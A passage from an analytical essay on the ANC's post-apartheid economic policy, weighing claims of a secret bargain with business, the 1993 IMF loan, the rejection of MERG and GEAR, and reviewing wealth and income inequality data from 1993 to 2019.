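Thabo Mbeki, who was deputy president from 1994 and president from 1999, and the finance minister Trevor Manuel make a bolder defence. The Conversation's *Economic policy remains hotly contested in South Africa* counts both among those who hold that the ANC always supported a mixed economy, free trade and a growing black business class. If so, the ANC had no socialist commitments to give up. In *Observations by Thabo Mbeki to mark the 30th Anniversary*, Mbeki (2024) says that GEAR complemented the RDP rather than replacing it. He calls it "entirely false" that the ANC's programme was a first step towards socialism.

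This argument has some merit. In *Decisions/concessions made by the Mandela-led ANC during the transition*, Suttner recalls that the ANC had already argued for a mixed economy in its 1988 constitutional guidelines and had never declared itself for socialism. Communists wrote the economic section of the Freedom Charter, but Freund (2014) notes that its ambiguous language also allowed a liberal or social democratic reading. Turok, one of its main authors, has said that the British Labour Party influenced him. Oliver Tambo, who led the ANC in exile, avoided discussing socialism or capitalism at all.

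But "always" is hard to reconcile with Mandela's 1990 statement that changing the policy on nationalisation was inconceivable. Campbell writes in *Nelson Mandela and Capitalism* that the ANC long advocated nationalising much of the economy. Myburgh describes Mbeki in *Mbeki's revolutionary nationalist agenda* as instrumental in persuading the party to drop its socialist economic policies, which implies that the party once held such policies.

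Vishnu Padayachee and Robbie van Niekerk have the best reply, because they concede that the ANC was not socialist. In *Shadows of Liberation*, they trace a social democratic tradition in the ANC back to a 1943 document, *African Claims*. Albert Luthuli, who led the ANC in the 1950s, wanted a "democratic social welfare state" on the model of post-war Britain, with full employment, a national health service and strong trade unions. Padayachee and van Niekerk argue that the leadership gave up this tradition when it rejected MERG's plan in 1993 and the RDP in 1996. "Mixed economy" describes nearly every economy in the world, so the leaders could keep using the phrase while dropping most of the redistribution it had stood for. The ANC can still have given up a great deal even if Mbeki is right that it was not socialist, because a national health service is compatible with privately owned mines.

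Mbeki's defence is also hard to reconcile with the arguments from war and markets. If ANC leaders had always wanted a market economy with a black business class, neither generals nor bankers had to force it on them. Yet the camp that The Conversation describes says both that the ANC had always favoured a mixed economy and that it had no alternative to free-market policies in the 1990s. If ANC leaders had no wish to pursue other policies, being unable to pursue them does not excuse their choice.

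A defender can answer this objection by being more specific. The ANC may have conceded job guarantees under pressure and promoted black business because it wanted to. Or its leaders may have changed their minds. In Suttner's account, economists in the leadership briefed Mandela on the changed world economy, he was shocked, and he came to believe in good faith that the new course was the best way to reach the old goals. This account is coherent, but it gives up the claim that the ANC had wanted the same thing all along.

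Padayachee and van Niekerk tell a less flattering version of the same story. In a passage from their book quoted in The Conversation, they write that policymakers were "intellectually seduced in comfortable surroundings" and then outmanoeuvred. On that reading, the leaders made a choice but sincerely believed they had none.

In *Will Madiba's Long Walk to Freedom Ever End?*, the economic historian Johan Fourie treats GEAR as the ANC leaders' own plan, rather than one forced on them, and says that it worked. He gives most of the credit to Mbeki, Manuel and Tito Mboweni, the governor of the Reserve Bank. This is the most straightforward way to defend the choice, and it depends entirely on GEAR's results.

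### What the settlement left open

The settlement does well by Slovo's test. The coalition was temporary, and the final constitution gave everyone rights of access to housing, health care and social security. Suttner says that the ANC never saw the 1994 settlement as final. It compromised to break deadlocks and expected the new order to give people the means to claim the rest of their rights. He cites the judge Dikgang Moseneke's point that the constitution permits expropriation in the public interest, and concludes that a lack of will has held back land reform. Petersen likewise finds nothing in the constitution that prevents a thorough redistribution of land.

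If the 1996 constitution already allows higher taxes and land reform, an ordinary majority in Parliament can enact them without a new founding bargain. This is also the best reply to people who want to tear up the settlement. In 2015 a position paper from Mandela's own foundation recast 1990 to 1994 as a time of failure. According to a critical article in The Conversation, the paper's logic led to scrapping the compromises and holding an "economic Codesa". The article attributes the idea that total victory was ever available to "malfunctioning hindsight", and describes formal democracy as a first step towards a just society.

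The critics answer that governments may be unable in practice to do what the law allows. In an extract in The New Inquiry, Kasrils says that the budget commitments of the transition "would tie the hands of any future governments". Turok rejects the charge of a sell-out, but writes that the property and sunset clauses served as a guarantee against radical economic measures. Compensation for land has to come out of a budget, and GEAR kept budgets tight. A later Parliament can raise company taxes, but it cannot make companies move their head offices back from London. The longer the governments after 1994 left their powers unused, the harder it would be for their successors to use them.

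Defenders who blame "later governments" also have to account for who served in them. Mandela was president until 1999 and Mbeki until 2008, and Manuel ran the finance ministry from 1996 to 2009. The argument is therefore a better defence of the constitution than of the people who negotiated it. Mbeki also does not regard every option as open. According to Politicsweb's *The ANC not for all the people*, a leaked document from his foundation called the ANC's adoption of expropriation without compensation a radical departure from the Freedom Charter and the constitution.

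Suttner also complains about how the ANC made its economic policy. From 1990 he organised discussions meant to help the party develop its policies, but he later concluded that they had had no influence. At the 1992 conference that adopted *Ready to Govern*, he was surprised to find a slim booklet of generalities, which delegates could hardly redraft in a few days. In 1996 a minister announced GEAR and declared it non-negotiable. When Suttner protested on the ANC's national executive, Mboweni replied that the party had considered the plan. As Suttner understands it, the party's economic subcommittee was briefed only after the plan had been drafted.

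He now accepts that a government must sometimes act faster than a movement can deliberate, and he does not believe that business bought Mandela. But he defends compromise on the assumption that people will later use the opportunities it creates. By his own account, the ANC's members were losing their say over policy in the years when they might have used those opportunities.

### The defence in 2025 and 2026

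The argument tends to revive around Mandela's birthday in July, and in July 2026 the Mail & Guardian ran several defences of him. Songezo Zibi, who founded the party Rise Mzansi, began his with an internet legend that the authorities had replaced Mandela in prison with a lookalike, who then made the deal with the National Party. Zibi argues that nobody had defeated the apartheid government, but he has relatives who have been out of work for their entire adult lives, and he understands why people think nationalisation would have spared them this. Monama (2026), in *Mandela's legacy deserves neither blind veneration nor reckless denigration*, is less sympathetic to the "TikTok revolutionaries", who in his view judge choices they never had to make.

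Many defenders now put most of the blame on corruption and state failure. An article on Mandela's legacy in The Conversation argues that blaming the constitution deflects responsibility from the ANC, which put loyalists into key state institutions and weakened Parliament's control over ministers. But defenders disagree about when the decline began. Naidu (2026), in *Mandela's dream betrayed by each of his Presidential successors*, starts with Mbeki's arms deal and his stance on HIV/AIDS, then turns to the scandals under Zuma and Ramaphosa.

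In his 2024 speech, Mbeki describes steady progress until the end of 2007, when the ANC replaced him with Zuma as party leader. He attributes the change of leadership to a "counter-revolution" by former apartheid security men, working through undetected agents inside the ANC. He says the old security services refused to hand over lists of these agents after 1994. They may have refused, but that is weak evidence of a plot to choose the party's leader.

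In his 2019 interview he gave a more ordinary explanation. ANC reports had warned since 1997 that people were joining the party to enrich themselves, and the state electricity company had begun to neglect maintenance by 2006 or 2007, when he was still president. Turok traces the corruption further back, to ANC leaders who were impatient in 1994 for power and its rewards. If Turok is right, this explanation partly overlaps with that of the critics, who also say that the transition allowed people to use political office to become wealthy.

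Moeletsi Mbeki's account of how business bought off ANC leaders supports the critics, but he now puts much of the blame on what the new rulers did with power. In allAfrica's *The ANC Is Dying, and the DA Needs to 'Jettison Liberalism'*, an interview from November 2025, he says the African middle class took over in 1994. He thinks its biggest mistake was to develop itself through BEE and affirmative action while neglecting the black masses.

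The government's defence is more ceremonial. In June 2026 the deputy justice minister, Andries Nel, told a joint sitting of Parliament that the constitution was "the product of struggle, sacrifice and hope", according to allAfrica's *South Africans Called to Defend Constitution and Deepen Transformation* (2026). In October, *The Constitution's promise is still contested and still unfinished* (Pongweni, 2026) set out the views of three public figures. They agreed that the country had not kept the constitution's promises, but differed over whether the main fault lay in unequal economic power, weak implementation or the design of the constitutional order.

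Thabo Mbeki's foundation now has to defend the settlement against white critics as well. Afrikaner organisations went to Washington in February 2025 to seek support for cultural autonomy and a development fund of their own, and the Trump administration has attacked South Africa's policies on land and black empowerment. The foundation replied in September 2026 with a 123-page paper arguing that no country could undo centuries of racial discrimination in 32 years, and that giving up on redress now could lead to serious social instability (Kathrada, 2026, *Mbeki Foundation warns abandoning redress risks racial rupture in South Africa*).

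## Was there a secret bargain over economic policy?

In the extract in Africa Is a Country, Terreblanche attributes the ANC's change of policy mainly to secret meetings with business. His charge is easier to check than most versions of it because he gives places, dates and sums of money. Since he wrote, other researchers have gone through company minutes, IMF files and the private papers of some of the economists involved.

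### Dinner with Oppenheimer

Mandela did dine with Harry Oppenheimer, and became a regular guest at Brenthurst, the family's Johannesburg estate, according to The Conversation's *Harry Oppenheimer biography shows the South African mining magnate's hand* (2023), a review of opposition MP Michael Cardo's biography. The ANC's executive held its first meeting on South African soil in 1990 at Vergelegen, a wine estate owned by Anglo American, as Padayachee points out. Cardo acknowledges that Oppenheimer wanted to change the ANC's ideas about the economy.

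Terreblanche also says that in the early 1990s the mining companies as a group met ANC leaders regularly at Little Brenthurst, on the same estate. The company records that Cardo used show a later start. An extract from his book, City Press' *The Brenthurst Group role in crafting SA's economic future* (2023), dates the first meeting of the "Brenthurst Group" to 22 February 1994. The ANC asked for the meeting through Alec Erwin, a former trade unionist who was about to become deputy finance minister. He contacted the Anglo executive Bobby Godsell at Mandela's request. Mandela brought his economic team and three leading trade unionists, whose presence suggests that this was not a conspiracy against the left. Oppenheimer brought the heads of Sanlam, Old Mutual, Standard Bank and several other large companies. The group met about a dozen times in two years, and the public learned of it only near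 the end. The South African History Archive's *Newspaper articles with reference to the Brenthurst Initiative* lists a Sunday Times profile from May 1996 headed "Mandela's superclub".

A private club did meet on Oppenheimer's estate, but by February 1994 the ANC had already dropped MERG's plan and approved the IMF loan. Cardo finds no significant concession to business in Godsell's minutes or in the notes of Michael Spicer, another Anglo executive. Godsell remembered the meetings as almost entirely useless because everyone was too polite. The businessmen did suggest changes to the RDP, including firmer promises on the deficit and free trade, but Cardo thinks many others were giving the same advice.

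In his notes, Spicer summarised Mandela's opening remarks as "a guarantee of no radical policies that could damage our economy". This is awkward for Cardo, because critics suspect that the ANC gave business this kind of private assurance, and Mandela gave it two months before an election. But it falls short of a bargain, since the notes record nothing that business gave in return, and the ANC was saying much the same in public by then.

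Cardo's evidence has limits too. Oppenheimer's heirs commissioned the biography (Leon, 2023, *Wasp patriarchy leaps from pages of Oppenheimer biography*). The minutes and notes come from Anglo's own executives and start in 1994, so they can't rule out earlier meetings. Cardo also writes that business hoped for an end to exchange controls but that this was "never on the table". However, the government did relax the controls in stages and let Anglo move to London.

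### Nights at the Development Bank

Terreblanche's word is almost the only evidence for the night sessions at the Development Bank of Southern Africa, a state lender. He wasn't there and doesn't say who told him, though Padayachee believes he had good contacts inside the bank. According to Padayachee's summary of Terreblanche's book, the talks also involved American and British embassy staff, the National Party, the IMF and the World Bank. Talks among that many parties should have left some trace in a diary, a memoir or a diplomatic cable, but no one has published any such record. William Freund repeats the story in an article on MERG in *Revisiting the South African developmental impasse*, a 2013 journal issue edited by Pons-Vignon, Segatti and Bush, but his only source for it is Terreblanche.

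Padayachee and van Niekerk report that the economists who drafted GEAR from September 1995 also seem to have met at the Development Bank's headquarters. Someone looking back from 2012 could have confused those meetings with earlier ones, but this is only a guess. The bank may have been a convenient place for both sets of meetings.

The government, business and the ANC also discussed the economy in two bodies that were not secret, though few voters followed them. Derek Keys, a businessman who became the National Party's finance minister in 1992, set up a multiparty technical committee on the economy. Trade unionists, employers and officials met in the National Economic Forum.

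### The phrase that disappeared

"Growth through redistribution" was the ANC's slogan for the idea that higher incomes and better services for the poor would create demand for local industry and so make the economy grow. The ANC adopted it at a meeting in Harare in 1990. Terreblanche is right that *Ready to Govern* left it out in May 1992. He infers that the secret meetings were the reason.

Freund's chronology gives several public reasons for the ANC's move away from nationalisation. In November 1991 Mandela wrote in the Financial Times that South Africa had to choose between nationalisation and foreign investment. The next month, in Pittsburgh, he gave what Freund counts as his first speech rejecting radical economic policies. Early in 1992 he went to the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Chinese and Vietnamese representatives advised him against nationalisation, and by April the subject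 had nearly disappeared from the ANC executive's agenda. The World Economic Forum (2015) suggested that South Africa's market economy "owes much to those debates". However, the Forum has an obvious interest in saying so, and Mandela had begun to change his position before he went to Davos.

MERG also kept using the slogan for eighteen months after *Ready to Govern*, until the end of 1993. A secret agreement to abandon redistribution therefore seems less likely, because the leadership would have been letting its economists spend foreign donors' money on an idea it had already given up.

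### 26 September 1992

In *Lost in Transformation*, Terreblanche writes that by September 1992 the mining companies considered the ANC sufficiently "boxed in" on the economy, and that on 26 September they told the National Party it could accept the sunset clauses. This is the book's most precise claim and the one with the least evidence. Padayachee, who wanted to believe it, asks, "what did happen on 26 September 1992, Professor?"

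Terreblanche cites no document and names no witness. The date is no evidence of a private message either, because it is well known that de Klerk and Mandela signed the Record of Understanding that day. The claim would explain why the National Party gave up its demand for a permanent veto that autumn, since politicians who think property is safe can take more electoral risks. But de Klerk had other reasons to settle after a summer of massacres and stalled talks, and the ANC's executive had not yet endorsed the sunset clauses.

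The ANC's later behaviour also suggests that it had not already agreed its economic policy with the IMF. When IMF staff came to Pretoria in April 1993 to discuss a loan, the ANC was opposed to any borrowing before an election.

### The IMF loan

The loan is much better documented. The Los Angeles Times' *Mandela Wins IMF Pledge of $850 Million* (1993) reported it that September, as soon as Mandela had met the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus. Terreblanche called the loan "secret", according to Daily Maverick's *The IMF is neither our knight in shining armour nor a horseman* (2019), but only the accompanying letter of policy promises was secret, until someone leaked it to the newspaper Business Day in March 1994.

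James Boughton's 2012 official history of the IMF, based on the IMF's archives, shows that the old government's officials wanted the loan most. Capital was leaving the country, and the Reserve Bank was running out of foreign currency. Tito Mboweni, then an ANC economist, later said that the reserves covered about three weeks of imports. The ANC dropped its opposition after the parties agreed in July 1993 on an election date. The loan came from a scheme for countries whose export income had temporarily fallen, in this case because of drought and a low gold price, and the IMF had to approve it within six months of the end of the shortfall.

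Bond has pointed out that the drought had ended eighteen months before the IMF loan. The drought was partly a pretext, because the IMF was looking for a way to lend to South Africa without its usual conditions. But the shortage of foreign currency was real.

Mboweni also said that the loan came with no conditions, which isn't quite right. Loans of this type normally required no specific promises about policy, but the IMF demanded a statement of policies for 1994 because it couldn't tell what the next government would do. The finance minister had to sign the covering letter, and so did representatives of the Transitional Executive Council, the multiparty body that oversaw the run-up to the election. The statement made general promises. It warned against rises in real wages, favored markets over regulation, and set a goal of cutting the budget deficit to 6 percent of national income within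 a few years.

The critics' best document is a letter published in Padayachee and Fine (2018), *The role and influence of the IMF on economic policy*. On 5 November 1993 Trevor Manuel, then head of the ANC's economics department, asked MERG to comment on the draft promises. John Sender, a British economist on the MERG team, replied that if the ANC accepted the theory behind them, "a wide range of policy options become closed". The ANC's economic leadership therefore had a written warning before it agreed. Sender also crossed out the worst phrases and suggested lobbying the Clinton administration and the Scandinavian and Dutch representatives at the IMF. None of his changes appeared in the final text. Padayachee and Fine don't know whether the IMF rejected them or Manuel never sent them.

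Padayachee and Fine nevertheless conclude that the loan was a symbol of the ANC's turn to the market and did not cause it. One of their arguments, that South Africa never drew the loan, is probably wrong. They base it on a Treasury official who told them in 2017 that he couldn't remember the country ever drawing on an IMF facility. But their own figures show South Africa repaying the loan in eight quarterly instalments in 1997 and 1998, and Boughton lists the country among the IMF's four largest African borrowers of the 1990s.

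Their main argument still holds. The promises covered a single year, and the IMF could not enforce them in 1996. Terreblanche saw an early version of GEAR in the letter, and the two share an outlook, but GEAR's deficit target was 3 percent, half the figure in the letter. The new government also kept turning the IMF down. Two of Camdessus's deputies went to South Africa in 1995 and came back with nothing. In October 1996 Mandela met Camdessus, agreed in principle to a loan of several billion dollars, and told the press that the country wanted the IMF's help. The ANC vetoed the loan the same day. South Africa ended up with what Padayachee and Fine call "IMF-type policies without IMF financial support".

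### How the ANC dropped its own economists

The ANC alliance had set up MERG around the end of 1991, after Mandela asked the Canadian prime minister for help with economic expertise. Its director, Vella Pillay, was an exile who had worked for many years at the Bank of China in London. Its leading figures were Sender and two other British economists, Ben Fine and Laurence Harris, and Padayachee sat on the steering committee. MERG assumed that South Africa would have a capitalist economy.

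MERG's plan, *Making Democracy Work*, relied on public investment to start growth. The state would borrow somewhat more at first, tax the well-off more heavily, introduce a capital gains tax and spend less on the military. It would use the money for schools, housing and 2,000 clinics. A minimum wage would give the poorest workers more to spend. As the economy grew, tax revenue would rise and the deficit would shrink. MERG also wanted to open the country to imports only slowly, steer private capital towards manufacturing and bring the Reserve Bank under state supervision.

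The ANC launched the report at a Johannesburg hotel on 3 December 1993. Padayachee and Fine write that the three South African signatories signed the IMF letter the same day. Manuel presented the report and soon made clear that it would not become policy. Mandela withdrew the foreword he had promised and did not attend the launch.

Freund's summary says that the ANC rejected MERG "at the behest of business", but his account also describes problems within the project and weak support from its likely allies. Business hated the plan, and the newspaper Business Day had already called Pillay an "economic populist" with quaint ideas. But Stephen Gelb, who was supposed to build MERG's economic model, left because he thought the plan neglected the country's shortage of foreign currency. An Australian with little knowledge of South Africa quickly built a replacement model. Another researcher, Alan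 Hirsch, was so alarmed by the first presentation that he complained to the ANC behind Pillay's back. Gelb and Hirsch both later worked on GEAR. The union economists, who might have defended MERG, had put their energy into the National Economic Forum and the RDP.

### What Padayachee and van Niekerk found

By 2013 Padayachee had good reason to accept Terreblanche's theory. He had helped to run MERG and seen the ANC discard the group's work. He had also criticised the ANC's handling of the loan at the time in *Dealing with the IMF*. In his review of *Lost in Transformation*, he wrote that secret talks, if they took place, would help explain why Manuel had dismissed MERG so contemptuously.

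He and Robbie van Niekerk then looked for the evidence missing from Terreblanche's book. *Shadow of Liberation* (Padayachee and Van Niekerk, 2019) draws on archives, private correspondence and about 35 interviews with people who took part. In an article summarising their findings, they call Terreblanche's claim "unproven" and say there is no credible evidence of a conspiracy between the ANC, Western governments, the apartheid state and the international lenders. This conclusion deserves some weight, since a plot would have been a comfortable explanation for MERG's defeat, but their low opinion of the people who defeated it deserves a little more suspicion.

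In their account, the ANC's economists were clever but inexperienced, and some had only a few weeks of training from the World Bank and the bank J.P. Morgan. They spent much of their time reassuring investors, farmers and businesspeople. They produced few written proposals and never reported systematically to the ANC's branches. Their counterparts were the Treasury, the Reserve Bank and the government's economic advisory service, which had favoured freer markets since the early 1980s and, by agreement, stayed intact through the transition. The National Party's proposals on the central bank, the national debt and the budget usually won "almost by default".

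The Reserve Bank is their best example. According to *Negotiating liberation*, Daily Maverick's review of the book, the National Party and Keys worked hard to put the bank's independence in the constitution, while the ANC negotiator Mac Maharaj recalled little resistance on his own side. The review also quotes the judge Dikgang Moseneke, who wrote that the negotiators made "no pact" on how to achieve the equality the constitution promised. In his view, they never faced the economy's structural inequality.

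Padayachee and van Niekerk's most surprising finding comes from interviews with senior Anglo executives, who said that business had expected to concede more redistribution than the ANC eventually asked for. If so, the ANC gave up demands that business might have accepted. But the executives were speaking twenty years later, when they had good reason to remember themselves as generous and saying so could no longer cost them money. Their account also fits poorly with the reaction to MERG in 1993. The plan called for a capital gains tax and a minimum wage, which were fairly moderate demands, but the business press treated it as a menace.

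The two researchers did find one secret process, inside the elected government. A small group from the Treasury, the Reserve Bank, the World Bank and the universities began work on GEAR in September 1995, when Chris Liebenberg, a former banker, was finance minister. The rand began to fall only in February 1996, after false rumours that Mandela was ill, and by October it had lost 20 percent against the dollar. The currency crisis therefore can't explain why the government wanted a new programme, though it may explain why ministers published GEAR so hurriedly and refused to negotiate over it.

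Business was campaigning at the same time. In March 1996 the South Africa Foundation, a lobby group that members of the Brenthurst Group had recently revived, gave Mandela a plan called *Growth for All*. It proposed privatisation and a two-tier labour market with looser rules for some workers. Mboweni attacked it in public. Thabo Mbeki was privately furious, partly because GEAR would now look like a response to it, and Cardo writes that he then ruled out any special partnership with big business. But Freund, following a biography of Mbeki, says the ANC listened respectfully to the Brenthurst Group on GEAR and adopted some of its amendments. Cardo accepts that the businessmen may have hastened the change of policy.

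### Deal, persuasion or unpreparedness

A deal, the persuasion of ANC leaders and unpreparedness would each have left different evidence. If ANC leaders and business had struck a deal by September 1992, policy should have settled after that date, each side should have delivered something, and neither should have been surprised by the terms. But the ANC kept moving to the right until 1996, and its opponents were astonished. The journalist Patti Waldmeir, whom Padayachee and Fine quote, wrote that de Klerk's government "could not believe their luck". Spicer recalled that business often struggled to work out where ANC policy was heading. When the ANC government drafted a labour law in 1995 that gave workers strong protection, the businessmen asked for a Brenthurst meeting for the first time, but largely failed to change the law.

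Black empowerment deals fit the theory better, because Sanlam and Anglo passed assets to prominent ANC figures. But a transfer that follows a policy can be a reward, an investment in future goodwill or a response to political pressure, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which.

The record fits well with the view that ANC leaders had come to believe in free markets, because they went further than anyone required and kept going once they were free to stop. GEAR's deficit target was stricter than the IMF's, and a World Bank report had suggested that a deficit of 10 percent might be desirable at first. As minister of trade and industry, Manuel offered the world trade body faster tariff cuts than its rules required. The government refused the IMF's money in 1996 and kept the policies. There is also a plausible record of how the leaders changed their minds. Manuel attended a short course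 at the World Bank in early 1992, and he said that the Mont Fleur scenarios, a planning exercise that August, had made everything clear to him.

This explanation is weakened by the fact that ministers who act out of fear can appear to act out of belief. A minister who expects investors to pull their money out will also set stricter targets than the IMF asks for, and may later say that he believed in them. Freund thinks the ANC's fear of capital flight was genuine and rational.

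If the ANC gave ground on economic policy because it was unprepared, it should have done well where it had experienced people and organised members, and badly where it had neither. It won on the vote and on labour law, where it had experienced negotiators and the unions, and it gave way on the Reserve Bank, the debt and the budget. Unpreparedness can explain that pattern without a secret agreement, but it can't explain what happened to MERG, a finished plan from the ANC's own economists. A team that only lacked ideas would have welcomed the plan, but the ANC's leaders turned it down because they already preferred something else. Unpreparedness is also a weak explanation for GEAR, which the government drafted after more than a year in office.

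Most likely, the ANC's economic leaders changed their minds between 1991 and 1993, out of both conviction and fear, and the movement, which had few economists and weak internal debate, could do little to stop them. A deal of the kind Terreblanche describes is unlikely, but smaller private understandings are much more plausible. Padayachee and Fine report, from an anonymous source they consider very authoritative, that as early as 1991 Mandela told the Reserve Bank's governor, Chris Stals, that he would like him to stay on.

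### Gains without a bargain

Rejecting the conspiracy does not clear everyone involved, although people who reject it sometimes write as if it did. A mining house wants to move capital abroad because that suits its shareholders, and a minister wants to relax exchange controls because he thinks this will attract investors. Both get what they want, and the mining house gains a great deal, without either promising the other anything.

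Cardo dismisses the idea of a bargain, but according to The Conversation he concludes that transferring shares to ANC figures produced an unhealthy alliance between big business and dependent politicians, for which Oppenheimer and Anglo share the blame. Padayachee and van Niekerk agree with GEAR's fiercest critics about the harm it did and disagree only about how it came about. Their book also records that Oppenheimer and another businessman, Douw Steyn, offered homes and security to Mandela and other ANC leaders. Favours like these create loyalties even when there is no agreement about the budget.

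A pact in O'Donnell and Schmitter's sense requires an agreement. There is a published agreement on the constitution, but on economic policy there are only private assurances, shared assumptions and later rewards. Critics who call these a pact are using the word too loosely.

### Records that could settle it

One authentic document could still prove Terreblanche right, if it dated from before the end of 1992 and showed both sides agreeing to terms. The obvious place to look is the Brenthurst Library on the Oppenheimer estate. Cardo described the library's papers to Lockdown University as a treasure trove. Letters or diaries from 1990 to 1993 could show who came to dinner and what they discussed. The Development Bank's visitor records, if they survive, could confirm or refute the story of the night sessions. De Klerk's cabinet papers for September 1992 should mention any message from business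 about the sunset clauses. Drafts of *Ready to Govern* in the ANC's files might show who cut the slogan and why.

The IMF's archives could at least show whether Manuel passed on Sender's objections. If he did, the correspondence should record it. The archives' catalogue lists the staff report on the loan request (IMF, *South Africa*, 1993), and Boughton used the mission chief's memoranda from the same months.

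Without documents, the remaining evidence is testimony. Padayachee complained in 2013 that the leading ANC figures were "very reluctant and coy" about the period. Several later gave interviews to him and van Niekerk, but none confirmed the secret talks. Terreblanche's informants at the Development Bank would be the most valuable witnesses, but he died in 2018, and his book doesn't name them.

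## Who has owned and earned what since 1994

Terreblanche's charge that whites kept the economy covers wealth, annual income, landholding and control of the big companies, which have changed at very different speeds since 1994. Inequality in total wealth has barely changed, but black South Africans, who had hardly any of the highest incomes in 1990, now have a large share of them.

### Wealth

South Africa keeps no register of personal wealth, and rich people tend to leave their shares out when they answer surveys. Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin (2021), in *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993-2017*, therefore estimated wealth from the income it produces. They took the Reserve Bank's totals for the houses, pensions, shares and other assets that households own, used tax returns and surveys to see who receives the income from each kind of asset, and divided the totals in the same proportions.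 For example, they assumed that someone who receives a thousandth of all dividends owns a thousandth of all shares. They relied on surveys for debts and owner-occupied houses, which produce no income.

By this method, the richest 10 percent of adults owned 86 percent of household wealth in 2017, and the richest 1 percent owned 55 percent. The richest 3,500 people owned about 15 percent, slightly more than the 32 million adults in the poorest 90 percent combined. The poorest half owed more than they owned. Wealth was more concentrated in South Africa than in any of the six other countries with comparable figures, which included the United States, Russia and India.

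Between 1993 and 2017 the top tenth's share of wealth fluctuated between 80 and 90 percent with no lasting trend. Most of the movement came from a mortgage boom that left more households in debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The share of the top 0.1 percent, however, rose from 22 to 31 percent. Wealth is about as concentrated among people under 40 as among people over 60, so the rich are not simply people who have had longer to save. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that inheritance explains much of the concentration.

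Their estimate of the level is more reliable than their estimate of the trend. Detailed tax records begin only in 2010, so for earlier years they corrected the surveys by the gap between surveys and tax records in later years. The Reserve Bank may undervalue housing, but when they doubled the value of housing, the top tenth still owned about 80 percent of wealth.

The tax records don't give anyone's race, so the top tenth's share could stay constant even if its racial makeup changed greatly. Czajka and Gethin (2025), in *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, report that the average white person owned 35 times as much as the average black person in 1993 and 12 times as much in 2019. They use "black" to mean African, as do the income figures below. A second estimate, closer to the raw surveys, puts the 2019 gap at about 17 times.

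Those gaps are enormous, but black South Africans now outnumber whites by 11 to 1. Multiplying the averages by the size of each group suggests that whites together owned about 6 times as much as black South Africans in 1993, and 1 to 1.5 times as much in 2019. The calculation is rough, and wealth is very unequally divided among black South Africans. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the transition left white ownership unchanged.

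### Income before taxes

Economists usually measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has all of it. It equals the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the average income. With a Gini of 0.66, the average gap is 1.32 times the average income, and with a Gini of 0.70 it is 1.40 times.

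Terreblanche had good evidence when he wrote that South Africa's Gini coefficient had risen from 0.66 to 0.70. *Trends in South African Income Distribution and Poverty*, by Leibbrandt, Woolard and colleagues, gives the same figures for 1993 and 2008, based on national surveys. It also reports that inequality had grown within each racial group.

Czajka and Gethin later added tax records and the national accounts to the surveys, which brought in top salaries, dividends and the profits that companies keep. Their Gini for income before taxes is therefore much higher, at 0.80 in 1993. It rose to 0.86 in the mid-2000s, in line with Terreblanche's claim, but had fallen to 0.81 by 2019. The decline had already begun when he published *Lost in Transformation*. Czajka and Gethin have no tax data from before 2002 and assume that the earlier surveys missed top incomes to the same extent as later ones,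 so the 1993 figure is less certain than the later figures.

The table gives their estimates of how national income was divided, in percent.

| | Population, 1993 and 2019 | Income before taxes and grants, 1993 and 2019 | Income after taxes, grants and public services, 1993 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.0, 7.3 | 65.2, 40.9 | 51.8, 28.6 |
| Black, richest tenth | 7.6, 8.2 | 12.5, 30.5 | 12.9, 24.0 |
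| Black, other nine tenths | 68.3, 74.0 | 12.2, 17.0 | 24.9, 36.0 |
| Coloured | 8.5, 8.3 | 5.5, 7.6 | 6.4, 8.0 |
| Indian and other Asian | 2.6, 2.1 | 4.7, 4.1 | 4.0, 3.5 |

The white share of income fell by more than a third, but so did the white share of the population. Dividing one by the other shows that the average white person earned 5.0 times the national average in 1993 and 5.6 times in 2019. The gap between white and black incomes narrowed because black incomes grew faster, from a very low base. The average white income was about 16 times the average black income in 1993, 17 times in the mid-2000s and 9 times in 2019.

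Nearly half of that narrowing came from the richest tenth of black South Africans, whose real incomes roughly tripled. Incomes in the poorer half of the black population rose by 40 to 50 percent over the same 26 years. If the richest tenth's incomes had grown only as fast as those of the tenth below, the average white income would still have been 12 times the average black one. The richest tenth's share of all black income rose from 51 percent in 1993 to 64 percent by 2019. Czajka and Gethin compare the average income of this group to Italy's, that of other black South Africans to Zimbabwe's, and that of whites to Denmark's.

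The racial makeup of the top of the income distribution changed much faster than that of the bottom. In the early 1970s, more than 95 percent of the best-paid tenth of South Africans were white. By the late 2010s, 44 percent were black. In the top 1 percent, where income from capital matters more, the black share rose from almost zero in the early 1990s to 24 percent.

More recent official figures, which cover whole households, show a smaller but still very wide gap. Black households earned 21 percent of what white households did in 2022/23, according to TimesLIVE's *Stubborn wage gap* (2025). Charts from Stats SA, the national statistics agency, show 73 percent of white-headed households in the richest fifth of the country, compared with 14 percent of black-headed households.

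### Taxes, grants and public services

Terreblanche's belief that the poor had become poorer was true of their market incomes between 1993 and the mid-2000s. The average income of the poorest half of South Africans, before any help from the state, fell by about a fifth in that period, though it later recovered. But the poor live largely on what the state provides, and the state provided much more over time.

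The best-known part of this is cash grants. The government introduced a child support grant in 1998 and later widened it, and pensions and disability grants grew as well. Fewer than three million people received a grant in the mid-1990s, and about 19 million do now. Millions of unemployed adults also receive a smaller payment that began during the pandemic. The state has also built more than three million houses and given them to poor families, but most are far from jobs, and many owners waited years for a title deed.

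To measure the effect, Czajka and Gethin subtracted every tax from each person's income and added grants, schooling, health care and other public services. These adjustments lowered the Gini coefficient by almost 17 points in 1993 and about 22 in 2019, on a scale of 100. After taxes and services, the richest tenth's share of national income fell from 54 to 49 percent, while the poorest half's rose from 13 to 17 percent. Inequality on this measure therefore declined, although inequality before taxes did not. South Africa remains one of the most unequal countries in the world on both measures.

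They value a public service at what the government spends on it, so a year in a school where the children don't learn to read adds as much to a family's measured income as a year in a good school with the same budget. Anyone who thinks public services have got worse will find their result too optimistic. But spending did rise between 2005 and 2019, from 6 to 9 percent of national income on education and from 3.5 to 5 percent on health.

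Most of the increase in redistribution came after 2005, when the net transfer to the poorest half rose from 10 to 14 percent of national income. In the first decade after apartheid, the period of GEAR and its deficit targets, the government paid for new grants largely by spending a smaller share of national income on health and education. Taxes and spending overall became no more redistributive in that decade.

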